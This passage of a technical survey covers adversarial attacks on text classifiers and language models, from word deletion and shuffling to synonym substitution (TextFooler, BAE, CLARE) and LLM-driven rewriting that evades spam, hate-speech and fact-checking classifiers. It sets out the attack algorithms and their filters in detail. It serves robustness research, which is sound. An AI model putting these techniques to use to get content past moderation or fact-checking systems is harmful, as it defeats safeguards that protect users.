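Moradi and Samwald conclude that the models are generally more sensitive to character edits than to word edits. The averages for three of the models here support this, but the word average combines operations with very different effects. Deleting a word reduced BERT's performance slightly more than the average character edit did, while repeating a word reduced it about a quarter as much. A different selection of word edits could have reversed the conclusion.

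The deletion losses are fairly reliable because annotators had checked the labels, although 200 samples are too few to tell the models apart. The reordering losses are less reliable. Moradi and Samwald assumed for the accuracy test that reordering would not change the meaning, so nobody checked those samples. In their study with readers, however, they grouped reordering with the operations that may change or destroy the meaning. Some of ELMo's 21.7-point loss may come from texts that had no right answer.

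ELMo's performance fell least under character edits, which Moradi and Samwald attribute to the model building its word representations from characters. Pruthi and colleagues found that character-level models did worst, but their tests searched for the most damaging misspelling instead of picking one at random. XLNet was the most robust to reordering, possibly because it is trained to predict words in many orders.

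The first edit lowered the models' scores more than further edits did. Across all five tasks, scores fell by 7–12 points after one word edit and by 13–17 points after up to four.

### Keeping the answer when the meaning is gone

Those tests mostly treat a changed answer as a failure. A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the text no longer supports any answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) exposed this failure with input reduction, which uses a search to choose which words to delete.

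Input reduction scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls without it, much as TextBugger does. It then deletes the least important word and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same, whereas TextBugger edits the most important words to change the answer. Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from the model's gradient and used a beam search to find the shortest text that still produced the same answer.

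Feng and colleagues tried this on questions about a passage, questions about an image, and natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They shortened the question or the hypothesis and left the passage, image or premise intact.

One passage describes how the inventor Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. The search cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. Another question asked where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the passage named the practice sites of two teams. The search removed "Broncos" first, which made it impossible to tell which team the question was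 about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 90%.

The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words for questions about passages, 2.3 for questions about images, and 1.5 for inference. Feng and colleagues gave the original texts to one group of crowd workers and the reduced texts to another.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| questions about a passage | 80.6% | 31.7% |
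| questions about an image | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| inference, correct label "entailment" | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| inference, correct label "neutral" | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| inference, correct label "contradiction" | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The models answered all these examples correctly both before and after the reduction, because the search stops before the answer changes. The figures in the "neutral" row barely change, probably because "neutral" is a sensible label for a meaningless fragment. Workers who compared a reduced text with one cut at random to the same length had little preference for either.

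Shuffling tests for the same failure without deleting anything. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair in MNLI, a large inference dataset, moving every word from its original position. RoBERTa labeled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the right label to at least one shuffled version.

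The 98.7% is weak evidence, because someone guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Stronger evidence comes from the pairs RoBERTa had originally labeled correctly. It still gave the right label to 70.7% of their shuffled versions, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The model was also highly confident in these answers.

Two experts in natural language inference labeled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right because Sinha and colleagues had picked shuffled versions that it labeled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the model and the experts.

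Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) compared deletion, repetition and shuffling in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. They used the model's gradient to find the least important half of the words, then either deleted those words or replaced them with copies of an important one. Crowd workers judged whether the resulting text made sense, and the researchers counted how often RoBERTa kept its original label.

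| Operation | Judged meaningless by readers | Same label, inference | Same label, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| shuffle all words | 94.2% | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| delete the least important half | 85.8% | 69.4% | 82.5% |
| overwrite that half with an important word | 100% | 49.7% | 81.3% |
| random guessing | – | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Gupta and colleagues argue that such texts have no correct label, so a reliable model should pick one at random with low confidence. That standard is too strict for sentiment analysis. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled a review that called a film's performances "thrilling", and their model still labeled it positive. A person would do the same, since nothing in the shuffled version suggests dislike. The argument is much stronger for natural language inference, where the label can depend on who did what to whom, which shuffling can obscure.

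Across five tasks, Pham and colleagues found that 75–90% of correct answers stayed the same when the words were shuffled. On a sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7%, about chance. The models mostly answered that the shuffled sentences were unacceptable, which is right, but half of those answers counted as errors because the researchers scored them against the labels of the unshuffled sentences.

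### Do large models still ignore word order?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated these experiments on eight large language models without training them on the task. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives an edit:

R = 100 · (accuracy after edit − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

An R of 100 means that the edit did not lower accuracy, and 0 means that accuracy fell to chance. On MNLI, the six models with full results kept 32–52% of their advantage over chance after a complete shuffle. Sinha and colleagues' figures imply about 60% for RoBERTa, so the larger models are somewhat more sensitive to word order, though the two tests shuffled words slightly differently.

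On ANLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to fool strong models, the same six models kept only 2–26%. Deleting every determiner, such as "the" and "a", damages the grammar but seldom the meaning, and the models kept 91–95% on both datasets.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap between the datasets to giveaway words. In MNLI, a hypothesis containing "not" or "never" is often a contradiction, and the model can still use those words after a shuffle. To test whether the models had instead memorized MNLI, the researchers made 368 new sentence pairs, some in MNLI's style and some without its giveaways. With the nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. The models could not have memorized these new pairs, so a large part of the apparent robustness comes from the dataset.

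Word order affects large models' internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 for intact text, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received scrambled words.

Whether reordering words affects the answer depends on the task. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of written reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked models for the final answer. The models scored 62–90%, compared with 0–3% when random words replaced the originals. They may have found the answer among the shuffled words without following the argument.

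Models sometimes answer nonsense questions that follow a familiar sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model that correctly answered "Where is Paris located?" also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. This was not typical, as the three models they trained on such patterns scored 93% on average with the original wording but only 13–24% with random words in the same pattern.

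### What "robust" should mean

A classifier that labels every review "negative" has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score, because no edit changes its output. It would also score perfectly on the five deletions of "The food was not good" if they all kept the original label.

A robust model should therefore keep its answer if the original label still holds after an edit, and change it if the edit changes the label. If the edit leaves no basis for any label, the model should decline to answer or at least report low confidence.

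In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used 50 problems from the programming site LeetCode to test whether models keep or change their answers when they should. They first deleted 10% of the remaining tokens at each of ten steps. Programs from the three models tested still passed the original checks 85% of the time, about as often as with the full text. In a separate test of six models, they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", so that the old program was no longer correct. The models abandoned the old program in only 54% of cases. That figure may be too high, because any program that failed the original checks counted as having adapted.

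The deletion result is less extreme than the paper suggests. Ten steps that each delete 10% of the remaining tokens leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the prompt, whereas the paper describes 90% of it as gone. The models had probably seen these well-known problems in training, and the function name in the prompt often revealed the task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced that name with a neutral one, the pass rate after deletions fell to 65%.

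Training can make models less likely to answer nonsense. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labeled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal text stayed at about 91%. Feng and colleagues used the same approach on reduced texts. Afterwards, the shortest question that produced the answer about Tesla was "spend Astor money on?", which a person can make some sense of. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) adds an "invalid" label and trains models to give it to shuffled text.

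Newer chatbots have improved on a related test, BullshitBench, whose 100 nonsense questions were written from scratch rather than made by perturbing real ones. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time before late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena reports that extended reasoning made most other model families worse at detecting nonsense.

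Teaching a model to reject broken sentences can make it a worse classifier, because a sentence can lose its grammar without losing its meaning. A person could easily write "The food not good", which is ungrammatical but should plainly be labeled "negative", and a model that had learned to call it invalid would get it wrong.

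## Substituting words that fit the sentence

Readers can usually tell when a word has been deleted. Replacing the word instead avoids leaving a gap, as long as the new word has roughly the same meaning and fits the words around it. Early methods matched only the old word's meaning. Later ones use a language model to fit the replacement to the sentence, which removes most of the bad grammar but can easily reverse the meaning.

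### Synonyms chosen without the sentence

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Their method, PWWS, tries every listed synonym of a word and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. To decide which word to replace first, it multiplies two numbers:

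priority = saliency × fall in confidence with the best synonym

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) explains that saliency is the drop in the classifier's confidence when an "unknown" marker replaces a word. A word therefore gets high priority if the classifier depends on it and it also has a damaging synonym. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) calls the procedure greedy because each step makes the replacement with the largest immediate effect, regardless of how it affects later choices.

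WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS doesn't identify which sense the writer meant. The adjective "good" shares entries with "skillful", "honorable" and "ripe", so PWWS could change "The food was not good" to "The food was not skillful". TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves stopwords unchanged and changes no word twice, but it has no further check on grammar or meaning.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, replaces the dictionary with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with related meanings have similar vectors. The algorithm works as follows:

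1. Rank the words by how far confidence falls without each one, as TextBugger does, leaving out stopwords. If deleting a word changes the classifier's answer, its score also includes the rise in confidence in the wrong label.
2. For the top word, collect the 50 words with the nearest vectors, and drop any whose cosine similarity to it is below 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
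4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a neural network scores the new sentence as too far from the original.
5. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise, use the one that lowers confidence most and move on to the next word.

This is fairly safe for the running example. The stopword list includes "not", so the negation stays. Jin and colleagues also used word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, so "bad" should not be a candidate to replace "good".

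TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, about three per review. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Each word has a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so a substitute may not fit the sentence. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". "Grates" is related to "grating" but has the wrong ending to describe a noun. "Lanky" and "emaciated" can both describe a thin person, but the reviewer meant that the film lacked substance. The part-of-speech filter may have let "grates" through because "grating" can also be a verb form.

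Jin and colleagues report similar errors. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", which uses the wrong sense of "show" and the wrong verb ending. Replacing "biking" with "motorcycle" produced "A man with headphones is motorcycle". *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) shows TextFooler changing "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", presumably because of the phrase "spitting image".

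Other replacements are grammatical but unnatural, such as "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction". The sentence-similarity check catches some bad candidates. For example, "melrose place" became "melrose spot" with the check and "melrose mise" without it. But the check can only choose from the listed candidates, and *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that such lists contain few true synonyms.

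Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, added a stronger filter to TextFooler, using the language model GPT-2 to reject candidate words that fitted the sentence poorly. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the attack success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0%, so most of TextFooler's successes had evidently depended on words that did not fit.

### Letting a language model propose the word

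A masked language model can use the rest of the sentence to propose words that fit. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym method might replace "poor" with "broke", which fits only when "poor" means having little money. A masked language model given "The restaurant service was" is more likely to propose "terrible".

Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's prediction. It then replaces the chosen word with a mask and uses BERT to generate 50 candidates for that position. BAE can also insert a word beside an existing one. It changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which a BERT classifier labeled negative. TextFooler changed the same sentence to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises."

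A substitute can fit the sentence but change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that if BAE masks "good" in "the food was good", BERT may propose "bad". Both words fit, and the mask hides the only word that shows the writer's opinion. Maheshwary and colleagues make the same point with "I love this movie", where the model might well propose "hate". TextFooler has the opposite weakness. Its substitutes may keep the meaning but not fit the sentence, because its vectors represent the original word but not the sentence around it.

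Researchers have tried several ways to preserve the original word's meaning. BAE, for example, filters out a replacement if it changes the part of speech or if the similarity between the original and new sentences is below 0.8.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving "cat" visible should keep the predictions closer to it. This also saves time, because one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so they use a dictionary to remove antonyms for sentiment tasks.

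When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into t pieces, BERT-Attack considers K predictions for each piece, giving Kᵗ combinations. It turns these combinations back into words and ranks them by how well BERT can predict them.

Maheshwary and colleagues give BERT both the original sentence and a copy with the word masked. They then reject candidate replacements whose word vectors are too far from the original word's. They report that their method makes fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but acknowledge that some remaining candidates are not synonyms.

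Fluent candidates do not guarantee a stronger attack. Against a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, BAE's replacements cut accuracy from 95% to 31%, while TextFooler cut it to 27%. Accuracy fell further, to 25%, when BAE could only insert words, and to 12% when it could replace a word and also insert one beside it. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's predictions may not work well against a classifier built from BERT, because the two share most of what they learned.

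### CLARE step by step

Li, Zhang and colleagues developed CLARE, which makes three kinds of edit using a masked language model, usually a smaller version of RoBERTa. The examples below illustrate these edits on the sentence "The food was not good" and are not model output.

- **Replace** puts a mask over one word and fills it. "The food was not ___" can become "The food was not great".
- **Insert** adds a mask after a word and fills it. "The food was not ___ good" can become "The food was not very good".
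- **Merge** puts a single mask over two neighboring words. "___ was not good" can become "It was not good".

CLARE's merge operation can also delete a word, by filling the mask with one of the two words it replaces. Merging "not good" into "good", for example, would delete the negation. But Li, Zhang and colleagues allow merges only inside noun phrases, such as "The food", because this makes the output more grammatical.

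For each mask, CLARE builds a set Z of permitted words:

Z = { z : p(z | masked text) > k and sim(original, new text) > ℓ }

Here p is the probability the masked language model assigns to word z, and sim is the cosine similarity between the two texts. Raising k makes the output more fluent, and raising ℓ keeps it closer to the original, but raising either one makes the attack harder.

CLARE then chooses the word from Z that leaves the classifier with the least confidence in the correct label y:

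z* = the z in Z that minimizes p_f(y | new text)

where p_f is the classifier's confidence. The table shows how this might go when the mask covers "good", with invented numbers and thresholds of k = 1% and ℓ = 0.7.

| Candidate | Probability in context | Similarity | In the permitted set? | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 12% | 0.93 | yes | 90% |
| bad | 10% | 0.90 | yes | 20% |
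| fresh | 4% | 0.85 | yes | 93% |
| ready | 3% | 0.60 | no, too dissimilar | – |
| palatable | 0.2% | 0.91 | no, too improbable | – |

CLARE would replace "good" with "bad". "Bad" fits after "not" about as well as "good" did, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged, so the substitution could pass both thresholds. It also lowers the classifier's confidence the most, which is correct because "The food was not bad" is no longer a complaint.

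This selection rule is biased toward invalid replacements. A replacement can lower the classifier's confidence in "negative" either by misleading it or by making the text less negative, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. A good classifier's confidence should fall most when a replacement changes the sentiment. If such replacements pass the similarity threshold, CLARE will therefore tend to choose them over harmless synonyms.

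The last step is to decide the order of edits. CLARE finds the best word for each kind of edit at each position, which gives up to 3n possible edits for a text of n words. It scores an edit a by

s(a) = −p_f(y | text after a)

and keeps only the highest-scoring edit at each position. Continuing the example, suppose that the classifier starts with 95% confidence in "negative" and that these are the best edits:

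| Position | Best edit | Result | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | merge "The food" into "It" | It was not good | 94% |
| food | replace with "pizza" | The pizza was not good | 91% |
| was | replace with "is" | The food is not good | 94% |
| not | insert "just" after it | The food was not just good | 30% |
| good | replace with "bad" | The food was not bad | 20% |

CLARE applies the highest-scoring edit first and stops when the classifier's prediction changes or it reaches a limit on edits. Here it would stop after substituting "bad" and report a success with one changed word. The second-highest-scoring edit is no better, since "not just good" is praise. An antonym dictionary like BERT-Attack's would filter out "bad" but not "just".

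Allowing only one edit per position prevents successive substitutions such as "New York" to "Seattle" to "Boston". But CLARE generates all the edits from the original text, so two edits that each fit the original may not fit together.

BAE and BERT-Attack choose which word to attack before generating its replacement, whereas CLARE takes the replacement into account when choosing. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps by restricting CLARE to replacements on news stories. It still succeeded slightly more often than BERT-Attack, at 66.7% against 63.4%. However, CLARE is slow because it must run the classifier on every permitted word for every edit. It took about seven seconds per text (0.14 texts per second).

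The table summarizes the five methods.

| Method | Source of replacements | Main safeguard for meaning | Order of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | the synonym list itself | saliency times effect of best synonym |
| TextFooler | nearest word vectors | adjusted vectors, sentence similarity | effect of deleting the word |
| BAE | BERT, word masked | sentence similarity | effect of deleting the word |
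| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | antonym dictionary, sentence similarity | effect of masking the word |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, word masked | sentence similarity | effect of the best edit itself |

A method described as context-aware may still take its replacements from a fixed list of synonyms. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as adapting to whole documents. The implementation it describes uses BERT to find influential words but takes the replacements from WordNet, collecting synonyms from every sense of the word.

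### Perplexity and grammar errors

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as though it were guessing among 50 equally likely options each time. Lower values usually mean more fluent text. The values depend on the model that does the scoring, in this case a small version of GPT-2, so they are not comparable across studies that use different models.

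These results are for Yelp reviews, which had a perplexity of 51.5 before they were altered. "Added grammar errors" is the average increase in errors per text, as counted by LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker.

| Method | Attack success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
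| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

CLARE did best on every measure. It added about a fifth as many grammar errors as TextFooler, partly because it changed fewer words. Per changed word, TextFooler added about three times as many errors as CLARE, while BERT-Attack and CLARE were almost equal. Most of the improvement in grammar seems to come from proposing words with a masked language model, and little from CLARE's extra kinds of edit.

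Perplexity and grammar error counts also measure different things. The filtered TextFooler and BERT-Attack had nearly the same perplexity, but the filtered TextFooler added more than four times as many grammar errors as BERT-Attack.

The success rates are harder to compare with earlier ones. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 95.6% to 5.1%, a success rate of about 95%, compared with about 93% for TextFooler. Li, Zhang and colleagues got much lower rates for both methods and found TextFooler ahead. They tested only texts of up to 100 words, gave every method the same similarity check and kept the punctuation because they had found that removing it makes the classifier easier to fool. Any of these choices could explain the difference, so it is safest to rank methods using results from a single study.

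Neither perplexity nor the error count shows whether the label is still correct. "The food was not bad" is grammatical and easy to predict. In the GPT-2 example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, doubling a letter raised perplexity far more than replacing "good" with "bad".

Several of CLARE's published examples read well but change the original meaning. In the premise of one inference problem, a character snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work, and the correct label is "neutral". CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier then predicted "contradiction". That prediction is defensible because the new premise suggests that the spell did what she expected.

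Another example is an encyclopedia entry, labeled "company", about a New York clothing store called Yellow Rat Bastard. CLARE added "Mall" to the store's name, and the classifier labeled the entry "building". A person might well choose that label too. Both cases raise the attack success rate.

Using perplexity to judge CLARE is also partly circular. CLARE accepts only words to which RoBERTa gives a high enough probability, and GPT-2, which computes the perplexity, learned from similar kinds of text, so CLARE comes close to requiring low perplexity. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the probability threshold in their test on news stories, perplexity rose from 86.0 to 162.8 and the number of added grammar errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71, while the success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%.

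Removing the similarity threshold, by contrast, raised the success rate only to 82.4% and barely changed perplexity. So the threshold, CLARE's only safeguard for meaning, blocks few attacks, while the part that keeps text fluent blocks many. Given the "not bad" example, this is more likely because the threshold is too permissive than because words that fit the context usually preserve the meaning.

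*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* reports that LanguageTool, which is used to count grammar errors, misses many wrong verb endings, as in "One man testify". It is also unrealistic to expect substitutions to add no errors. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that even when people chose the substitutions, 34.7% of the altered texts had more grammar errors than the originals, compared with 37.1% for the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and 56.5% for TextFooler.

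### Rewriting the whole sentence

Word-by-word methods are unlikely to turn "The food was not good" into "I've had better meals", which is still a complaint but shares no words with the original. A large language model can make this change from a short instruction.

*FLEX* (2025), a fairness benchmark, uses this approach without any search. It prompts GPT-3.5 to "Paraphrase the sentence" and uses the result as a test question. A second prompt limits the change to at most two important words. A third deliberately alters the question to force a choice between two biased options, so it tests something other than paraphrase.

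Attacks written with fixed instructions rarely fool a strong model. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack, an earlier method that uses set prompts to ask a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. It succeeded at most 1.15% of the time against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, on five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news.

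Sultana and colleagues had much more success by letting the attack respond to failure. In their method, Dynamic Deceptor, language models take on the jobs that ranking and candidate lists do in TextFooler:

1. One model explains why the target classified the text as it did.
2. Another turns that explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. A third rewrites the text.
4. A fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original.

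If the target still answers correctly or the similarity score is too low, the models get that feedback and try again, for up to eight rounds. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset.

It is uncertain how many of those successes are valid. The explanation in step 1 identifies the features that make a message look like spam, and the rewrite then changes them, but some of those features may be the reason the message is spam. The highest success rate was for hate speech, where a rewrite that sounds harmless may have become less hateful. The method relies on the similarity score to rule this out, but that score also comes from a language model.

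Llama-3-70B's similarity score failed in a simpler version of the method, in which one model both plans and rewrites. Sultana and colleagues checked this version's successful spam messages by hand and found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, though Llama had scored them as highly similar. On both spam datasets, this version had a higher success rate against Llama than the full method, possibly because shortening a message is an easy way to stop it looking like spam. Llama also never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so its ratings were closer to a yes-or-no judgment than to a scale. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o for the similarity check instead.

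Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, use stricter checks. They test fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim true or false. A rewrite must score above a similarity threshold, keep the claim's core assertion and read as coherent, grammatical English. One model writes the rewrite, and another revises the first model's instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only the final verdict and has ten tries per claim.

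Rewriting succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against the systems built on large language models, while word and character edits, including TextFooler and CLARE, succeeded on at most 3.9%. The comparison favors rewriting, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge, because the older methods need the target's confidence scores. These systems do not reveal those scores, so the researchers had to run the older methods against substitute models and hope that the results would carry over.

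Even when a rewrite passes a check on its core assertion, hedging can change whether the claim is true. For example, "The mayor took bribes" may be false while "Some residents believe the mayor took bribes" is true, and a fact-checker is then right to accept the second. The defense that Bethany and colleagues propose targets complex sentences and hedging, which suggests that successful rewrites often contained them.

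Other studies rely more on the prompt. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models paraphrase truthful and deceptive statements to fool a lie-detection classifier. They get up to ten attempts at each statement and see their earlier attempts and the classifier's responses. Their instructions are to preserve meaning, grammar and naturalness. A model can fail to follow these instructions, so a filter or a reader still needs to check the results.

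Rewriting can change sentence structure as well as vocabulary, and it does not need the target's confidence scores. It also requires fewer queries. BERT-Attack queried the classifier 273 times per Yelp review and TextFooler 743 times, while rewriting took at most eight or ten rounds. The expense shifts to the models that do the rewriting. Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, or $70 for a test of 1,000 texts, and the simpler version cost 1.5 cents per text.

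Testers lose control over the size of the change when an attack rewrites whole sentences. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of automated peer review, measured how much different attacks altered the text of academic papers. TextFooler changed 8% and BERT-Attack 14%, and both kept a similarity score above 0.98. A method that rewrites sentences in a different style had a modification rate of over 130% and a similarity score of 0.86. A limit on edited words or characters would reject nearly every rewrite of this kind, including the faithful ones, so testers have to rely on the similarity check alone.

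A language model's failed attack is also weaker evidence of the target's robustness than a failed attack by CLARE. CLARE tries a definite set of words at each position, so its failure rules out those single edits. A language model samples rewrites at random from a practically unlimited supply, so another ten attempts might succeed. Sultana and colleagues expect their attack to become more effective as language models improve. If so, a target's measured robustness could fall from one year to the next even if the target does not change.

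Older methods remain in use partly because they are easy to run and compare. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates its defense with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, citing the TextAttack library's limited support for newer attacks. Limited support can't be the whole reason, since the library includes BAE. A defense that does well against these older attacks can handle replacements like "grates" and "lanky", but it may do worse against fluent ones.

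## Automatic checks on grammar and meaning, and what they miss

An attack can try hundreds of altered versions of one text, far too many for people to read, so a program has to filter out the invalid ones. This filter can affect the result more than the search for altered versions does.

### How a filter decides

The cheapest filters for meaning set a minimum cosine similarity between the word vectors of the old word and the new one. Some methods limit the distance between the vectors instead, but Morris and colleagues show that this amounts to the same thing. For vectors u and v of length 1,

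‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 · cos(u, v)

so a limit of 0.5 on the squared distance is the same as a minimum cosine of 0.75.

Word-vector filters ignore the rest of the sentence. Sentence-vector filters compare longer stretches of text by running the original and altered versions through a neural network called a sentence encoder, most often the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

In a long review, replacing one word barely changes the sentence similarity score, so several methods compare only the 15 words around each replacement. BAE also compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, which lets small changes add up. A threshold of 0.936 allows an angle of up to 20.6 degrees between consecutive versions. After four steps, the text could in principle be 82 degrees from the original, a cosine similarity of 0.13.

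Chiang and Lee, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list the minimum cosine similarities that common methods use. The last row is for a stricter version of TextFooler, described below.

| Method | Word vectors | Sentence vectors | Other check on grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.75 | none | perplexity |
| PWWS | none | none | none |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | part of speech |
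| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or lower | none |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | none |
| CLARE | none | 0.7 | none |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98 | part of speech, LanguageTool |

Published descriptions of these thresholds differ. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for TextFooler's word vectors, and Morris gives 0.5 as the sentence threshold for both TextFooler and BAE. Anyone comparing two studies should therefore check the code used in each.

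The grammar checker LanguageTool combines thousands of handwritten rules for English with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model that catches commonly confused words. An attack can use it to count errors before and after a change, and reject any change that raises the count.

Other attacks reject words to which a language model assigns low probability. This check works better when it compares each altered text with its original than when it applies a fixed cutoff, because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, tested this on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs and found that probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not matched in meaning.

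### Readers set stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues tested whether texts that pass these filters keep their meaning and grammar. They used TextFooler to attack BERT classifiers on Yelp reviews, long film reviews from IMDB, and one-sentence film reviews from the MR dataset. They also used the genetic algorithm to attack an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on IMDB.

For each combination, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each. Workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, because people may call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

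Altered texts needed an average rating of at least 4, meaning "agree". TextFooler's averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. According to LanguageTool, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's had more errors than their originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. Among 3,115 altered texts, LanguageTool found 123 wrong verb forms after "to", as in "want to knew", compared with 2 in the originals.

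Morris and colleagues then used workers' ratings to choose new thresholds. Workers first judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on their answers, the team set a word-vector threshold of 0.90. Keeping that threshold fixed, the team generated attacks at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings of 100 texts at each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the attacks preserved the meaning. This threshold applies to scores from a BERT encoder trained to rate similarity, so it is not directly comparable with thresholds for USE.

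TFAdjusted combines TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool can detect. The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted as attacks on BERT, including on the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, for which workers gave no ratings.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
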